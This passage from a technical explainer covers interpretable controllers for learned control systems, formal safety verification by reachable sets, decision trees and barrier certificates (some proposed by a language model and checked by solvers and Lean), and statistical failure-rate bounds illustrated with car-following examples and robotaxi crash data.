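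Much stronger models are now available, so the method can probably do better than these scores suggest. A stronger model alone would not remove meaningless conditions, because they come from an optimiser that can choose any number.

### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of data. It combines inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication into candidate formulas, and scores each by its error and length. It then modifies the best ones and refits their constants. For a controller, the data can be the states a teacher controller encountered and the actions it chose. A formula with a small average error on this data can still occasionally choose a dangerous action, as can one with high agreement with the teacher. The algorithm can also score each formula by how well it controls the simulated machine.

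A short formula can be easy to analyse. In the earlier example, acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − 30) − 0.4 × closing speed, the gap behaves like a weight on a damped spring if the car ahead holds a steady speed, so engineers can solve the equation exactly. A car that reaches a gap of 40 m while closing at 15 m/s never brakes harder than 5.5 m/s² and stops closing when the gap is about 10 m, compared with 1.25 m under the four-rule tree. The formula also makes a fault easy to see. The gap settles at 30 m at any speed, but two cars travelling at 30 m/s need 42 m.

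Longer formulas lose this advantage. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites several user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Size | Performance | What an assessor can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (VIPER) | 3 nodes for pole balancing, 769 for Pong, 9,757 for a simulated running robot | Equal to the network on the first two, 4% lower on the robot | The teacher, the labelled states and their weights |
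| Direct training (SYMPOL) | About 50 nodes on average | Equal to a network on pole balancing, far lower on spacecraft landing | Training results for the deployed tree itself |
| Exhaustive search | A few tests | Best possible for the listed thresholds and starting states | The complete list of what the search covered |
| Program search with a template | Up to five nested conditions | Laps 13% and 45% slower than the network's | The template and the teacher's answers |
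| Language-model search | Under 35 lines for Bosio and colleagues, 59 for Guo and colleagues | More landings than a network but worse failures | Every version with its prompt and score |
| Symbolic regression | Often a single line | Depends on whether a short formula suits the task | Candidate formulas with their lengths and errors |

The figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the routes. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks, and found that no type gave the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on simple control problems, but on average performed worse than them on simulated robots and Atari games.

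Exhaustive search and direct training are sensible first choices for a car-following controller with three inputs, because with either method the engineers deploy the same controller they trained. Distillation is worth the extra step when direct training fails and a good teacher exists. Whichever method they use, the engineers should keep the rejected versions, since an assessor may want to know why a simpler tree was not good enough.

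### What readers find and what they miss

A readable controller can be traceable, meaning that a person can follow every step from the readings to the action, or predictable, meaning that a person can also tell how it will behave in situations nobody has shown them. VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong is traceable, and if it is well balanced, finding one action takes about nine comparisons. But it has 385 leaves, and nobody can keep that many rules in mind and say what the tree will do over a whole game. Vos and Verwer trained a tree with at most 32 leaves to swing up and balance a pole, and they thought even that tree might be too large to interpret exactly, although they could explain parts of it. If the engineers cannot describe a tree's strategy without running it, the tree is too large for human review to provide much evidence for the safety case.

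A small controller can still be hard to predict, because behaviour depends on the whole closed loop. When a car travelling at 20 m/s is 200 m from a stationary queue, the car-following formula makes it accelerate slightly. The car later brakes at no more than 1.8 m/s² and stops about 30 m from the queue, but a reviewer would probably report the initial acceleration as a fault. The four-rule tree looks more sensible, but a car using it crashes into the same queue.

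Experiments with human readers have mostly measured opinions. Kohler and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong controllers from four methods, and the researchers' own short programs received the highest ratings for clarity and trust. The ratings do not show whether the participants could have predicted a mistake. *ReShap* (2026) describes a better test, in which people see a game state and a readable policy and work out the action, but this only measures whether they can trace one decision at a time. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still necessary. None of these studies measured how many deliberately planted faults readers could find in a controller, which is evidence a safety case would need.

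In some cases, reading a learned controller has revealed that it relied on the wrong cue. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Reading the tree showed that it had learned to follow the wall and did not use the goal's position. When they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree headed for the goal. Kohler and colleagues (2024) found that one of the six tests in their Pong program used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights almost always move together in training, so the scores did not reveal the mistake. They changed one variable name, and the program then also worked against an opponent that stands still after returning the ball. In both cases, however, the readers had a good idea of what to look for, because the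 grid was designed to test for this kind of mistake and earlier research had described the one in Pong.

Bastani and colleagues distilled a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver, a program that searches for any state that breaks a requirement, then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The neural teacher did not make this mistake, so the copying had introduced it. With this counterexample, a person could find the bad decision in the tree and correct it with one extra rule. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the corrected tree never loses the simplified game.

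## Proving that the controller stays within safe limits

The solver's proof about simplified Pong covered every game that the corrected tree could play. Test runs cannot cover every case for a car, because each run starts from one state, and the gap and closing speed can take infinitely many values. To cover all of these values at once, engineers mainly either compute every state that the closed loop can reach or find a boundary that it cannot cross.

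### A reachable set by hand

A rule with a single threshold can illustrate the first method. Once per second, the car brakes if the gap is below 30 m and otherwise holds its speed. In each second the gap shrinks by the closing speed, and braking then cuts the closing speed by 4 m/s, but not below zero. At the start, the gap is between 28 and 32 m and the closing speed is between 4 and 5 m/s.

These two ranges form a rectangle of possible states, which engineers call a box. The first step is to cut the box at 30 m, because cars with a gap below 30 m brake and the others do not. The next step is to advance each piece in time separately. A piece's new smallest gap is its old smallest gap minus its highest closing speed, and its new largest gap is its old largest gap minus its lowest closing speed.

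| Time | Cars that start below 30 m | Cars that start at 30 m or more |
|---|---|---|
| Start | gap 28 to 30 m, closing at 4 to 5 m/s | gap 30 to 32 m, closing at 4 to 5 m/s |
| 1 s | gap 23 to 26 m, closing at 0 to 1 m/s | gap 25 to 28 m, closing at 4 to 5 m/s |
| 2 s | gap 22 to 26 m, not closing | gap 20 to 24 m, closing at 0 to 1 m/s |
| 3 s | gap 22 to 26 m, not closing | gap 19 to 24 m, not closing |

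The cars in the right-hand column hold their speed for the first second. This brings all their gaps below 30 m, so they all brake from then on. After three seconds no car is still closing, and every further step gives the same boxes. The gap therefore never falls below 19 m. The boxes enclose the reachable set, meaning all the states that the closed loop can reach from the starting states. A car that starts at 30 m and 5 m/s goes to 25 m, then 20 m, then 19 m, so the bound could not be higher.

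The same calculation can include sensor errors. Suppose the radar reading may be wrong by up to 1 m either way. A car with a true gap between 29 and 31 m may then brake or hold its speed, so both pieces of the calculation have to include that range. The cars that hold their speed now start at 29 to 32 m and reach 24 to 28 m after one second. Even a true gap of 28 m gives a reading of at most 29 m, so all of these cars brake at the next decision. Their gap falls to 19 m at the lowest, then to 18 m, which is the new bound. The engineer still has to justify the 1 m figure with evidence about the radar.

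Boxes usually contain some states that no car can reach. After one second, the left-hand box includes a car at 23 m that is not closing. Only a car that started at 28 m and 5 m/s can be at 23 m by then, and it is still closing at 1 m/s. The reachable states form a slanted parallelogram that fills two thirds of the box. Verification programs keep the whole box because boxes are easy to calculate with. This enlargement is called over-approximation.

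If the enlarged box stays within the safe limits, so does every real state inside it, which proves that the controller is safe. An overlap with the unsafe region may be a false alarm, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no car can reach. For example, a cruder program might not cut the first box at 30 m and might let every car in it take either action. It would then include a car that holds its speed at 28 m and goes on to 23 m, 18 m and 17 m. If the requirement were a gap of at least 18 m, the program would report a violation, although no car following the rule would do this.

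### VESPA

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, automate this calculation for decision trees and use the failures it uncovers to retrain them. Each test in such a tree compares one measurement with one threshold, so a tree with *L* leaves divides the possible states into *L* box-shaped regions R₁ to R_L, each with its own action. If Sᵢ is the collection of boxes after *i* steps, the next collection consists of the boxes

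f̂(b ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ), for every box b in Sᵢ and every leaf j.

Here b ∩ Rⱼ is the part of box b that lies in the region of leaf j, and aⱼ is that leaf's action. The function f̂ moves this part forward by one step and encloses the result in a new box.

The number of boxes can grow very quickly. If a tree has four leaves and every box overlaps all four regions at every step, one box becomes about a million after ten steps. VESPA discards duplicates and any box that lies inside another box with the same action. This loses no information, but there can still be too many boxes to manage.

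VESPA can also use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes that may have slanted sides. A zonotope can match the slanted parallelogram in the example exactly. But cutting a zonotope at a threshold usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, so the program has to enlarge that shape into one. Boxes can be cut exactly, but they over-approximate the movement. König and colleagues used boxes for a task in which the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for a task in which position and speed are closely linked.

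The first of these tasks, CartPole, is a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. A run fails when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The controller earns one point for every step before that, up to 500, so its score measures how long it meets the safety requirement.

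König and colleagues tried to verify six trees, three distilled with VIPER and three trained directly with SYMPOL, all with average scores of at least 490. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, about four seconds of balancing, and the proof for one tree ended after 27 steps. Two of the VIPER trees had real failures within the 200 steps. One failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states, so a thousand test runs would almost certainly have missed the fault. The other four may or may not be safe for that long, because an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm and the program sometimes ran out of memory. A near-perfect average score is therefore weak evidence in a safety case, even when the score measures safety directly.

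When a proof fails, it gives VESPA a counterexample, which is a box of states that may break the requirement. VESPA traces this box back through the recorded actions, by ten steps for CartPole, to states where a different decision could still help. Retraining from the box itself would be pointless because the pole has already fallen by then. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier states, and the other half start from ordinary states to preserve what the tree had already learned. VESPA then repeats the proof on the retrained tree and rejects it if the proof does not get as far as before.

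On CartPole this raised the average verified horizon, the number of steps for which a proof rules out any unsafe state, from 63.8 to at least 92.7. An otherwise identical loop that used only ordinary starting states reached at least 85.2. That loop needed ten rounds of retraining to get there, while VESPA came close to the same figure after two. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ran out of memory, although CartPole has only four state variables. The retrained trees also performed worse, averaging a score of 423 instead of 496. König and colleagues suggest this is because retraining runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

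The results were better on MountainCar, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth in a valley to get over the top. The car had to reach the top within 200 steps from every standard starting position. König and colleagues divided these positions into 16,384 short intervals and checked each one. None of the original trees met the requirement, and on average the proof succeeded for 55.7% of the intervals. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for every starting position, and the average score rose from 84 to 92.

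Without counterexamples, the loop achieved a full proof in 46 of the 60 runs. Counterexamples added seven more, so most of the improvement came from retraining and checking again. The 60 runs started from only six different controllers, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would work on other trees.

König and colleagues also measured how many "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms. On MountainCar, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a starting position from which the car missed the goal. On CartPole, however, dividing the problematic part of the starting region into 16 smaller boxes let the proof get past the original point of failure in 16 of 21 cases. Some proofs had therefore stopped early because the boxes were too large, and an engineer who receives an "unsafe" verdict should try smaller boxes before changing the controller.

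### Between decisions

VESPA's model jumps from one step to the next, but a real machine also moves between steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a quadrotor drone that has to stay inside a corridor. The drone can be inside at every decision and still leave briefly between two of them. The paper's program therefore encloses the whole path between decisions, using a polynomial in time plus an interval that bounds the error.

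For the car with one threshold, this makes no difference to safety, because the gap only shrinks and so is smallest at the end of each second. The step-by-step model is cautious because it subtracts the full closing speed for each second of braking, although the car is slowing down during that second. If the brakes act smoothly and at once, the car whose gap fell to 19 m in the table stops closing at a gap of about 21.9 m.

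Schilling and colleagues proved that a tree with 177 nodes keeps the quadrotor inside its corridor and steers it to the end within 30 decisions. For a CartPole tree with five nodes, they proved that the pole stays up indefinitely. As in the car example, they could stop once further steps led only to states that earlier boxes already contained. They also proved that their MountainCar tree reaches the top within 132 steps, but König and colleagues point out that this and other earlier MountainCar proofs covered only 15 to 30% of the standard starting positions.

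Schilling and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every decision tree, whether the closed loop stays safe indefinitely, even when the system's movement is very simple. A verification program must therefore either stop after a fixed number of steps or sometimes fail to find an answer. In their experience, the difficulty depends less on the size of the tree than on how often a set of states straddles a threshold. They could not verify a controller for the harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down.

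### Barrier certificates

A reachable-set calculation follows the system step by step, so a longer horizon costs more. A barrier certificate avoids this with a function *B* of the state that acts as a fence. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use these conditions:

- *B* is zero or positive in every starting state;
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state;
- wherever *B* is exactly zero, it is increasing.

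The system could reach an unsafe state only if *B* fell from positive through zero to negative. The last condition rules this out, so the system stays safe indefinitely, and the proof doesn't require calculating its path. The proof does require that *B* is not flat where it equals zero. If the system moves in steps, the last condition becomes that whenever *B* is zero or positive, it is still zero or positive after the next step.

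Some researchers use the opposite signs. In Ren and Zhao's *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), the theorem makes *B* positive in the unsafe states, but the sentence introducing the theorem makes *B* negative. Either convention works, but an assessor has to check that a proof uses the same one throughout.

For a car that can brake at 6 m/s², a natural choice is

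B = gap − (closing speed)² / 10.

The second part is the distance the car would need to stop closing if it braked at 5 m/s², slightly less than its brakes can deliver. *B* is negative whenever the gap has gone to zero and the car is still closing. When the car brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks at the closing speed *v*, but the distance in the second part shrinks at 1.2*v*. *B* therefore grows at 0.2*v*, which is positive as long as the car is closing. A controller that always brakes at 6 m/s² when *B* reaches zero therefore keeps the car from hitting the one ahead, provided that the car ahead holds its speed.

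The four-rule tree from the first example does not meet this condition. When the car starts at a gap of 40 m and a speed of 15 m/s, *B* falls to zero at 10.8 m, but the tree does not brake hard until 10 m. Between those two gaps it brakes at 2 m/s², so *B* keeps falling, at a rate of 0.6*v*. The car still stops closing the gap with 1.25 m to spare. Failing the condition therefore shows only that this choice of *B* does not work, and another function might.

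A Lyapunov function is a similar certificate for stability, meaning that the system stays close to a chosen resting state or returns to it. The function has to be zero in the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never increasing. The car-following formula from the last section, acceleration = 0.05 × (gap − 30) − 0.4 × closing speed, has a simple one:

V = 0.05 × (gap − 30)² + (closing speed)².

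If the car ahead holds its speed, *V* changes at a rate of −0.8 × (closing speed)², so it never increases. In a collision the gap is zero, so *V* is at least 0.05 × 900 = 45. A car that starts with *V* below 45 therefore can't collide. From a gap of 40 m, this rules out a collision at closing speeds up to 6.3 m/s. At 15 m/s, *V* starts at 230, so the certificate can't rule out a collision, although the car does stop closing the gap in time. A certificate avoids the need to calculate the system's path, but in exchange it often fails to cover starting states that are safe.

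### Certificates from a language model

Checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. Cao and colleagues let a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, propose the function, and they accept it only after other programs have proved every condition. Their main example is a system with two state variables and two commands, u₀ and u₁:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

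The marks on the left-hand side stand for rates of change. The system starts within a distance of 0.6 from the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Both commands have to stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with the barrier

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

This barrier is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, positive inside it and negative outside. It leaves four statements to prove, which Cao and colleagues call obligations.

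| Obligation | Why it is true | Program that proved it |
|---|---|---|
| The commands stay between −1 and 1 | x/(1 + x²) always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 | The solver cvc5 |
| *B* is zero or positive in every starting state | It is at least 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 | The solver Z3 |
| *B* is negative in the unsafe disc | The disc's nearest point is 1.83 from the origin, where *B* is −2.34 | The solver Z3 |
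| *B* is increasing everywhere on the circle | It grows at a rate of at least 0.3 | Lean |

A solver proves an obligation by showing that no counterexample exists. The last obligation contains a cosine, which the solver Z3 does not support. dReal supports cosines but needs bounds on x₁ and x₂, and the problem has none. The remaining solver, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds.

Cao and colleagues then had the language model write a proof for Lean to check. Its first two attempts contained errors, and Lean's error messages helped it to correct them in the third. The argument starts from the rate at which *B* changes:

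2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, neither square exceeds 1, so the first term is at least x₁² and the second is at least x₂². Together they are at least 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term cannot be negative because a cosine is never below −1. The sum is therefore at least 0.3.

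Nobody has to trust the language model, because it can write the proof but cannot change the statement being proved, and an automatic check rejects proofs with gaps or added assumptions. The safety guarantee still depends on the equations, the solvers and Lean being correct. Solver errors matter especially because Cao and colleagues accept a solver's verdict without having Lean check it.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 safety and stability problems and obtained full proofs for 81. The whole run took two and a half hours. The model's first proposal was enough in 63 cases, and the other 18 needed feedback from failed attempts. For the 81 successful certificates, the solvers settled 253 of 296 proof obligations and Lean settled the remaining 43. Without Lean, the solvers proved all 41 certificates that involved only polynomials, but only 18 of the 40 that involved functions such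 as cosines.

Earlier tools supported 51 of the problems and solved 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those solutions passed when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. Cao and colleagues' own method solved 40 of the 51. Earlier tools often relax the conditions slightly, for example by leaving out a small area around the resting state or accepting a small numerical tolerance. An assessor who receives a certificate should therefore ask which conditions the tool checked.

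Most of the 105 problems come from the research literature, and only 25 have five or more state variables. All of them follow fixed equations, without random disturbances such as wind. The method suits controllers written as formulas, which the model often proposes along with the certificate. A decision tree, by contrast, changes its command abruptly at each threshold. If the tree chooses commands at discrete time steps, an engineer can check the discrete-time version of the last condition separately for each leaf.

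### Trees and neural networks

Researchers often justify learned trees by saying they are easier to verify than neural networks. This is true for a single decision. A person can check whether the four-rule tree ever accelerates at a gap below 10 m just by reading its branches. Checking this for a neural network requires a specialised program, whose running time in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

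Verification tools have become good at checking single decisions of trained networks. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) list many of these tools in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, but they describe proofs about the closed loop as much harder, because over-approximation grows with the number of steps. Developers test both kinds of tool in regular competitions, including *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) and the contest for closed loops with neural controllers that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

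Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct comparison of trees and networks in a closed loop, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. They trained groups of 5 to 30 trees to copy neural networks in tasks such as stacking blocks, moving aircraft parts and steering a small robot. They then verified both with the same method, which sorts states into groups by conditions such as "gap below 30 m" and works out which groups the controller can move between. The trees were faster to verify in all but one case, often by a factor of ten or much more. Some took seconds to verify, while the proof for the network they copied was unfinished after 12 hours. In most tasks the trees also performed about as well as the networks.

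Much of this advantage came from the software. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a program made for groups of trees. With two general-purpose solvers instead, verification took at least ten times as long on all but the smallest problems. They verified the networks with a single specialised solver, Marabou, and a faster one might narrow the difference. Their results also concern groups of trees, which are much harder to read than a single tree.

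In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted each network into a decision tree that makes exactly the same decisions. A proof about the tree therefore also applies to the network, so the machine can keep running the network. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on MountainCar, but only twice as fast on CartPole. The trees are not easy to read, because their tests compare weighted sums of all the measurements with a threshold.

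According to Schilling and colleagues, trees can be harder to verify than neural controllers because a tree can give very different commands in neighbouring states, and the verification program has to follow each resulting path. A neural controller with smooth output gives similar commands in similar states, so a set of states tends to stay together. Even so, their quadrotor tree was quicker to verify than the network it copied. To verify the network, an earlier team had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree needed no division and took 6.5 minutes according to the text of the Schilling paper, or 84 seconds according to its table. The network's figures date from 2019 and the two teams used different programs, so the comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage.

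For systems with a limited number of separate states, it may not matter what form the controller takes. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly. A verification program then computed each network's action in every state it could reach and calculated the probability of success. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the highest probability possible for any controller. As with distilled trees, however, high agreement with optimal actions did not ensure safety. In a further test with a requirement about fuel reserves, an edit that made one network match 98.4% of a list of optimal actions also made it break the requirement.

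Trees therefore have an advantage, but its size depends on the task and the software. A neural controller with a finished proof can have a stronger safety case than a tree that lacks one. If a proof fails, however, a tree is easier to repair, as in the Pong example.

### What a proof assumes

Every proof is about a model, and the example of the car with one threshold shows how much the result depends on the model's details. The calculations behind the rows of this table are all equally rigorous.

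| Change to the model | Smallest possible gap |
|---|---|
| None | 19 m |
| The radar reading is wrong by up to 1 m | 18 m |
| The car ahead loses 1 m/s every second | 16 m |
| Braking cuts the closing speed by 2 m/s each second instead of 4 | 16 m |
| The code uses the radar reading from one second earlier | 14 m |

The third and fourth rows change the dynamics, the equations that describe how the cars move. Engineers rarely know these exactly, but they can put a range into the model instead of a single value. If braking cuts the closing speed by anything from 2 to 4 m/s each second, the same method gives a smallest gap of 16 m for the whole range. Jain and colleagues did something similar for their robot, whose sensor readings change in complicated ways as it moves. Their model allows a range of possible readings, so a proof of safety also covers the real robot if its readings stay within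 that range. Wider ranges make a proof more realistic but also enlarge the boxes, and the program may then fail to prove that a safe controller is safe.

A proof also covers only its own time horizon and starting states. Bastani and colleagues proved a CartPole tree safe for 10 steps, about a fifth of a second, and acknowledge using several approximations. All six of König and colleagues' high-scoring trees pass a 10-step proof, including the two that fail later. Showing that the system is back among its starting states by the end of the horizon can extend a limited proof, because the same proof then applies again from there, as often as necessary.

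Computers also round numbers, which can matter when a state lies very close to a threshold. VESPA rounds the sides of every box outwards, so rounding can never cause it to miss an unsafe state. Rounding still affects its results. When König and colleagues verified each CartPole tree with and without its redundant branches, the average verified horizon was 63.5 steps for one version and 64.1 for the other, even though both make the same decisions. The controller in the machine rounds numbers too. If the car's software rounds the radar reading to the nearest metre, it treats a gap of 29.5 m as 30 m and holds its speed, and the gap can then fall to 18.5 m. The engineer can allow for this by adding half a metre to the sensor error.

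Finally, the code has to match the controller in the proof. VESPA's proofs are about a tree and a model of its surroundings, and those of Cao and colleagues are about formulas, but a vehicle runs compiled software. A programmer may have copied a threshold wrongly, mixed up km/h and m/s or put two branches in the wrong order. For a small tree, engineers can find most such mistakes by running the code just above and just below every threshold and comparing its actions with the tree's. This test would not reveal the delay in the last row of the table, because the tree in the code is correct and only its input is a second old. To find the delay, engineers have to run the whole system and measure when each reading arrives.

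## Estimating failure rates from tests and operation

A safety case needs tests as well as proofs because of faults such as the delayed radar reading. Even when the car passes every test, estimating how often it will fail requires a short calculation and some assumptions about how the engineers chose the tests.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the engineers draw each test at random from the conditions the machine will meet, and each test has the same probability *p* of ending in failure, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, engineers rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

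p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After *n* passes with no failures, the failure probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), with 95% confidence. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests passed | Highest failure probability | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000030 |

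A controller that has passed five tests may therefore still fail almost half the time. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to the 40 test runs it uses to grade controllers written by language models.

The 95% means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the controller is good enough, which would also depend on what the engineers knew before testing.

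Tests without failures can be weak evidence of safety. The pole-balancing tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a thousand episodes would have about a 0.012% chance of including a failure. König and colleagues would have needed about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. A computer can simulate that many, but a physical cart running four-second episodes would need more than three years of continuous operation. A thousand episodes without a failure would support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is correct but about 25,000 times the true rate.

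Whether such a fault matters depends on how often the machine faces the situation. If each of 100,000 cars caught up with a slower vehicle 100 times a day, a rate of 12 failures per 100 million encounters would mean more than one crash a day.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to the distance driven by driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. They used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

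The required test mileage increases as human drivers become safer. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 250 million miles. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, the US rate fell to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds millions more each week, so it has very probably passed 294 million since. But the calculation requires that many miles without a death, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. One death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles, and two deaths to about 617 million. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's published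 comparisons cover city streets.

### What the crash comparisons show

Less severe crashes are more common, so they give an answer after fewer miles. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
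| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The top row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With a count of three, the upper end of the 95% range for the long-run average is about nine, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The first figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It also depends on the researchers' judgement, because companies have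 to report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do. The researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes they decided a reasonable person would have told the police about, which were 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies.

Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures harder to interpret, because nobody inside an empty car can be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, because the two reductions would differ if empty seats had a large effect.

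The comparisons are less informative about whether robotaxis keep a safe distance. Front-to-rear collisions show one of the smallest improvements, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169, while junctions had 15 against an expected 404. The 88 include crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind, so the total cannot show whether the robotaxi itself follows too closely. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of 78 of the more serious crashes, found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

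IIHS says other companies do not publish the mileage needed for such a comparison. Small fleets also have too few miles for a clean record to mean much. Electrek reported that Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026. At the benchmark rate in the table, an average human driver has about a 24% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

### Combining a proof with tests

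The 3/*n* rule uses only the test results. If the engineers also have a proof, they should need fewer tests, and conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how many fewer.

Suppose the proof makes an assessor 90% confident that a certain fault is absent. In the remaining 10% of cases the fault is present and causes a failure with probability *p* in each test. If the fault is present, *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fault is present after *n* clean tests is

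0.1 × e^(−np) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−np)).

To bring this down to 5%, e^(−np) has to fall to 0.47, which happens when *np* is about 0.75. The assessor therefore needs 0.75/*p* clean tests instead of 3/*p*, a quarter as many.

The method is conservative because it assigns the whole 10% doubt to a failure rate of exactly *p*, which is the least favourable assumption. An assessor can rarely say how often the fault would cause failures if it existed. If it caused them much more often than *p*, tests would soon reveal it, and if it caused them less often, the claim that the failure rate is below *p* would still be true.

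| Confidence that the fault is absent | Clean tests needed | For a fault of 12 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9/*p* | 24.5 million |
| 80% | 1.6/*p* | 13 million |
| 90% | 0.75/*p* | 6.2 million |
| 95% | 0 | None |

The 90% is the assessor's judgement, which combines into one number any doubts about the proof's assumptions, such as the braking model and the match between code and tree. Critics distrust that number because nobody has measured it and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering it from 90% to 80% doubles the testing required, while raising it to 95% removes the need for testing, which gives a company that wants to release its product a reason to favour the higher figure.

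A track record would be a better basis for the starting confidence than judgement. By the 3/*n* reasoning, 29 similar proofs that had all held up in operation would support a starting confidence of about 90%. In the closest thing to such a record, only 11 of the 19 certificates that Cao and colleagues rechecked met the exact conditions. A controller whose certificate misses a condition is not necessarily unsafe, but an assessor who used 11 in 19 as the starting confidence would need 2.6/*p* clean tests, so the proof would reduce the testing only slightly.

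The tests also have to be able to reveal the proof's mistakes, so engineers have to run them on the physical machine. If they use a simulator with the same braking equations as the proof, an error in those equations affects both, and no number of clean runs will expose it.

Finally, the method applies only to a fault that could be completely absent. Using it for road deaths would require 90% confidence that the car will never be in a fatal crash, and no proof about a controller can support that while other drivers can run into the car. The method therefore can't justify cutting the 294 million miles to the roughly 73 million given by 0.75/*p*.

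### How tests mislead

All of these bounds assume that the tests resemble the machine's real work. Suppose the four-rule car from the first example passes 10,000 tests in flowing traffic, with closing speeds up to 15 m/s, which gives a bound of 0.03%. If one approach in 1,000 on real roads is to a stationary queue at 20 m/s, the car crashes in at least 0.1% of approaches, more than three times the bound. The bound is correct only for flowing traffic. Repeated runs can also add no evidence. If the simulator contains no randomness, 40 runs from the same starting state all end the same way and count as one test.

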